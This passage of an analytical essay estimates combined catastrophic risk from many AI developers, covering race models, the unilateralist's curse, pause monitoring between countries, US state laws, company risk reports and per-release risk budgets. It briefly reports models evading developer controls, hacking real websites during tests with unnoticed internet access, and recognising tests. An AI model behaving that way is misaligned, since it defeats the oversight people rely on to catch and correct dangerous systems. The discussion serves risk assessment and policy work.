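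Gan's answer depends on how a new company affects the industry's hazard. In the main version, the hazard at a given speed is the same however many companies there are, so each newcomer reduces the share that every other company bears. Two companies use 11% of their computing power for capability research and create a 53% risk of catastrophe. Three use 50% and create a 75% risk, and four use the maximum of 95% and create an 81% risk.

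In the other version, each company brings its own fixed hazard. Companies may slow down as the industry grows beyond three, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five, because more companies are creating it. The models therefore differ on whether an extra company speeds up the others, but it can add risk even if it doesn't speed them up.

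Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that share a risk of disaster. According to Gan, they find that a permanent race is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. To see how danger can stop a race, suppose that speeding up raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 75% but adds a probability q of a disaster that nobody survives. The company's chance of winning and surviving is then 0.75 × (1 − q), which is less than 0.5 when q exceeds one third, so even a selfish company would refuse to speed up.

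In Gan's model, companies race despite a 75% risk because most of that risk comes from their rivals, and a company can't remove that part by slowing down. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that companies would race at that risk, so the model isn't evidence against Fudenberg and Koh's result. In practice, companies will respond to their own estimates of the risk, so one that estimates it at 2% may race even if the true figure is 50%.

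### One mistaken judgment is enough

Companies can create this kind of danger even if none of them cares about winning. Suppose five well-meaning companies each have a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases its system is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten companies, it is 65%. Because any company can act without the others' consent, the outcome for everyone depends on the most optimistic one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

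The same thing happens with numerical estimates. If five companies' estimates of a risk are normally distributed around the true value, the lowest will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too low. A company that finds it is the only one that wants to go ahead therefore has good reason to doubt its judgment.

Requiring three of the five companies to agree would reduce the chance of a wrong release from 41% to under 1%. Requiring all five to agree would reduce it further, but would let one mistaken company block a safe, useful release. If each company had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block such a release 41% of the time.

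All these figures assume that the companies' mistakes are independent. If the companies rely on the same flawed test, the chance of a wrong release falls towards 10%, but a vote no longer helps. Companies could compare their estimates at the accord's regular meetings, though none of them has promised to wait for the others.

### Releases that nobody can undo

The unilateralist's curse matters most when nobody can reverse the decision. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can't be reversed, because anyone who downloads them can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it for as long as they like. A company that holds back a model today can still publish it next month, but if it publishes too early, it makes the decision for everybody.

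Suppose a model carries a 0.02% risk of catastrophe for each month that people use it. The total risk is 0.06% if its developer discovers the problem and withdraws it after three months, but 2.4%, or about 40 times as much, if copies stay in use for ten years. The real difference could be smaller, because people abandon old models and defences improve, or larger, because people find new ways to use the copies. Publishing a model too weak to cause a catastrophe doesn't carry this risk, and it lets outside researchers study how the model works. But a company that routinely publishes each new model could still release a dangerous one.

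Openness might also slow the race. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company publishes its capability research immediately, so they all advance together and none can get ahead. Each company's research also changes the shared danger and the shared arrival date in the same proportion, so each prefers the pace that is best for the whole industry. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model's hazard also covers only misaligned AI, not deliberate misuse of published systems.

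### Companies that can stop one another

Several capable companies may be safer than one if they can contain one another's failures. Amodei argues that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against systems that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Carlsmith suggests keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI, which depends on a similar hope.

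In the next table, each company has an independent 10% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI. Each of the other companies then has its own chance of containing it. The figures are invented and show the risk that at least one AI gets past every other company.

| Number of companies | Each rival has a 50% chance of containing it | Each rival has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 22% |
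| 5 | 3% | 29% |

Adding companies lowers the risk in the first column and raises it in the second. The benefit also depends on the companies having different weaknesses. If there is a 20% chance that one shared flaw would make all their defences fail, the 3% risk with five companies becomes 11%, slightly higher than with one company. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so this is a serious problem for the argument that having more companies is safer. But relying on one company is also dangerous, because others might be unable to resist its AI or the people who controlled it.

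### Restraint between countries

A common rule for American companies would not bind their foreign rivals. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If only the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing, some rules that lower the leader's own risk, such as a monthly limit on hazard, raise the world's total risk. These rules slow the leader late in the period, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

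Both countries can benefit from pausing together, but each is tempted to advance in secret while the other waits. To deter this, they need enough monitoring to discover a secret advance in time to respond. The less time they would have to respond, the more monitoring they need, and they will pay for it only if it costs less than they gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, monitoring meets this condition only if they would have at least 6.9 months to respond.

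At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, which leaves plenty of time. But both countries keep acquiring computers, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could move. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even if both countries have kept to it.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. If both countries also committed to safety research that the other could verify, the agreement would last 25.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These durations depend on invented values for what each country would gain or lose, but faster computers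 shorten the time available to respond whatever those values are.

Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Export controls could give the United States more time to respond by slowing China's research, though they might also make China less willing to cooperate. A hotline would help the two countries deal with accidents but wouldn't reveal a programme that either wanted to hide.

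The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on much more intrusive checks. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres while both countries paused from 2035 to 2040. This five-year pause would last more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example, so the plan would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or a limit on new computers.

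## Laws and safety limits that judge one model or company at a time

Inspectors might catch a country that was secretly advancing its AI, but they wouldn't know how much risk AI companies were creating together. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all set rules under which developers of the most advanced models assess their own systems, but none of these rules makes anyone responsible for adding up the results.

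### What the rules count

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same definition. People can recover from disasters of that size, so the laws cover far more than extinction or a permanent loss of control.

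Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter does not require a risk to involve a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. As Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the code names four kinds of systemic risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the code, a risk's tendency to compound and the difficulty of reversing it are also relevant to choosing which other risks to assess.

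| Rules | Harm covered | Single incident? | Who assesses the risk | What officials must total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Yes | The developer | Incidents, yearly from 2027 |
| New York | The same | Yes | The developer | Incidents, yearly from 2028 |
| Illinois | The same | Yes | The developer, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Incidents, yearly from 2029 |
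| EU code | Large-scale harm of four named kinds, and others the developer identifies | No | The developer | No total risk across companies |

The single-incident test leaves out harm that builds up. If criminals used one model in 100 attacks that killed ten people each, the thousand deaths would be 20 times the legal threshold, but no single attack would reach it. The gradual damage that Kasirzadeh fears would not count either. The test is sensible for deciding which events a company must report, since a company may never learn about harm spread across thousands of customers, but it is much less suitable for tracking cumulative risk.

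Outside checks are also limited. The Illinois audit is the strictest of them, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that some obligations in the act have no counterpart in California or New York. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the act's requirements and assesses its internal controls, so a company with a dangerous model could pass if it had followed its own procedures.

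State officials will hold some of the information needed to estimate the combined risk. Large developers must send them a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The laws don't require officials to combine these summaries, and the summaries don't have to include probabilities. But New York and Illinois let their agencies report anything else they consider relevant to safety, so either agency could publish a combined estimate.

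The yearly incident totals will probably leave out many near misses. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Without such harm, a developer must report a model's deception only if the model used it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It's debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would qualify, even though events like it could help people estimate how often early failures lead to worse ones.

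### What the companies report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to adding up risk across models. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report that covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than the state laws, for threats such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems.

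Anthropic gives its overall risk ratings in words rather than numbers. In April 2026, it called the overall risk after its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings to "low", as Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later said the change reflected its greater uncertainty after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

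Risk ratings such as "low" can't be added up until each is assigned a probability. If "low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every six months, six companies rated "low" for ten years would have a total risk of 11%. If it meant 1 in 10,000, the total would be 1.2%.

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI that automates research, and concluded that the argument had significant problems with rigour and didn't adequately support the report's risk rating of "very low". This doesn't mean that the true risk was higher. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

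The August report defines the risk from misaligned models as the total expected harm from their misaligned behaviour, after safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that this is true by definition but doesn't know how anyone could calculate it. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem in time. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosures.

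Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, each company tests whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability in areas such as biology or hacking, and strengthens its safeguards if so. OpenAI set its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the threshold in the state laws. Neither framework sets a limit on the combined risk from all developers.

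### Judging a release by what it adds

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because the total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

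This leads to marginal-risk reasoning, in which a company judges a release by how much danger it adds to what other AI systems already pose. Anthropic allows itself to use this argument, but if industry-wide risk is high and the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, provided this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stayed more careful than the rival.

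The marginal risks of individual models can add up to much less than their total risk. Suppose six companies each sell a model that could help terrorists build a weapon, and the chance of a successful attack is 6% if at least one of these models is available and zero otherwise. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, because the other five are on sale. All six marginal risks are therefore zero, even though the models together create a risk of 6%. That risk would fall only if all six companies withdrew their models.

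Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose existing models carry a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and companies accept any release that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. The first release can add only 0.01 percentage points. But each release raises the baseline for judging the next, so after 24 releases the yearly risk could be almost 1%.

The state laws are stricter than the companies' own safety limits in one respect. They let a developer ignore the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, but another general-purpose AI model, such as a rival's chatbot, doesn't count as a source.

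Marginal reasoning is also less convincing for loss of control than for dangerous information. A second model does little extra harm by repeating a weapon recipe, whereas each model that might escape adds to the total chance of an escape, unless it would fail only in the same circumstances as the others. Anthropic is right that a company acting alone may be unable to lower the total risk. But each company's releases add to the risk that its rivals call unavoidable, and the companies could reduce that risk by agreeing on a common limit.

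### A budget for 240 releases

Setting a risk budget means choosing an acceptable total risk and then dividing it among the releases. Six developers making four releases a year for ten years would make 240 releases. If people accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over that period, and the releases have equal and independent risks, the limit for each release is about 1 in 24,000. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per release would bring the total to 21%.

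None of the three state laws specifies how likely a disaster must be for its risk to be "material". A developer could reasonably decide that a 1 in 10,000 risk from a release is too small to count. If every developer did so and each of the 240 releases carried that risk, the total would be 2.4%, more than twice the budget, yet no developer would have identified a material risk.

The limit changes when releases share a cause of failure. The next table assumes that such releases either all have the same fatal flaw or all lack it, and that the flaw would become evident at the first release.

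| What the releases share | Number of separate risks | Risk allowed for each release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 | 1 in 24,000 |
| One cause per developer per year | 60 | 1 in 6,000 |
| One cause per year for the whole industry | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One cause for all ten years | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The last row allows each release 240 times as much risk as the first, which is safe only if the regulator is right about the shared cause. If a regulator allowed each release a 1 in 100 risk and the risks turned out to be independent, the total chance of catastrophe would be 91%. The strictest limit is safe in both cases, but it may block useful models unnecessarily.

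Most releases would probably combine shared and separate risks. If a flaw in a training method that everyone uses had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would use up half the budget, and each release could then add a risk of only about 1 in 48,000. A shared risk of 1% would use up the whole budget.

A budget based on releases would also be easy to get around. A company could combine four updates into one release, so that a much bigger advance used only one release's share of the risk budget. Models used only internally wouldn't count, although Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" as somewhat more capable than the best model it had released. The AI Futures Project's suggested monthly limits on each company's assessed risk would cover internal models, but someone would still have to estimate that risk.

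### Can a safety argument support 1 in 24,000?

Developers couldn't show from experience that the risk is this small. By the rule of three, they would need about 72,000 releases without a catastrophe, or 300 times as many as the budget covers. They would have to rely on an argument about why the model is safe, and that argument might be wrong.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the risk only if the argument is sound. The full calculation is

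risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

When the claimed risk is tiny, the second part can be much larger than the first. The table assumes that a release whose safety argument is flawed carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and that flaws in different arguments are independent.

| Risk claimed for each release | Chance the argument is flawed | Actual risk per release | Total over 240 releases |
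|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 24,000 | None | 1 in 24,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 24,000 | 1% | 1 in 7,100 | 3.3% |
| Zero | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 24,000 | 10% | 1 in 960 | 22% |

Even an argument meant to rule out catastrophe entirely can't meet the budget if it has a 1% chance of being flawed. Under these assumptions, at most about one such argument in 240 can be flawed. Nobody knows how often such arguments about AI are flawed, but experts in better-understood fields have made serious mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release about six megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

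If every developer relied on the same argument, with a 1% chance of being flawed, the total risk would be 1.9% instead of 3.3%. But if that argument were flawed, all 240 releases would be more dangerous than anyone thought, and the chance of catastrophe would be 91%. Using several separate arguments for each release would reduce the risk more, but like a reactor's backup generators, they could fail together, especially if they all depend on tests that a model can recognise as tests.

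The EU code makes some allowance for such errors. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, developers must compare each systemic risk with levels set in advance and leave a safety margin for gaps in their testing. Kennedys, another law firm, says a developer's safety framework should cover all its models, including those still in development. However, the safety margin applies to the risks from one developer's models, and doesn't reduce the risk each developer may add as the number of developers grows.

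*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers can't simply copy the reactor engineers' calculations. Engineers can divide a power plant into pumps, valves and generators with known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. A capable AI might also fail in ways that nobody had included in the risk model. Like Touzet and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to trace the routes to harm, but they want every assumption written down and each probability placed within a broad range, such as a factor of ten.

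Giving a range is more honest than giving a precise guess, but it is too coarse to enforce the budget. A limit of 1 in 24,000 falls within the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 240 releases, the total risk would be 0.24% if every release were at the low end of that range and 2.4% if every release were at the high end. Assessors could still use such ranges to reject a system whose risk was far too high.

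Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose updating the risk estimate continually while a system is in use. They define risk as expected harm, divide it among the system's data, hardware and model, and set a budget for each. They don't claim the three are independent, and they allow for other sources, including interactions between AI systems. In the basic version, though, each budget applies to part of a single system, so a regulator would still need to combine the results for all the systems in use.

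### One limit for every company

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web). Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would change over time. The White House Accord, by contrast, doesn't restrict how capable models may become.

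OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. If he is right, models could become more dangerous while their perplexity stayed within the limit.

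A better measure would make a shared limit much more useful. Companies that kept to it could no longer justify a more dangerous model by pointing to one another's, which would stop the gradual increase that marginal-risk reasoning allows. But a limit on ability wouldn't restrict how many models companies run or for how long. If ten models stayed just below the limit and each carried an independent 0.01% risk of catastrophe a month, their combined risk over ten years would be 11%.
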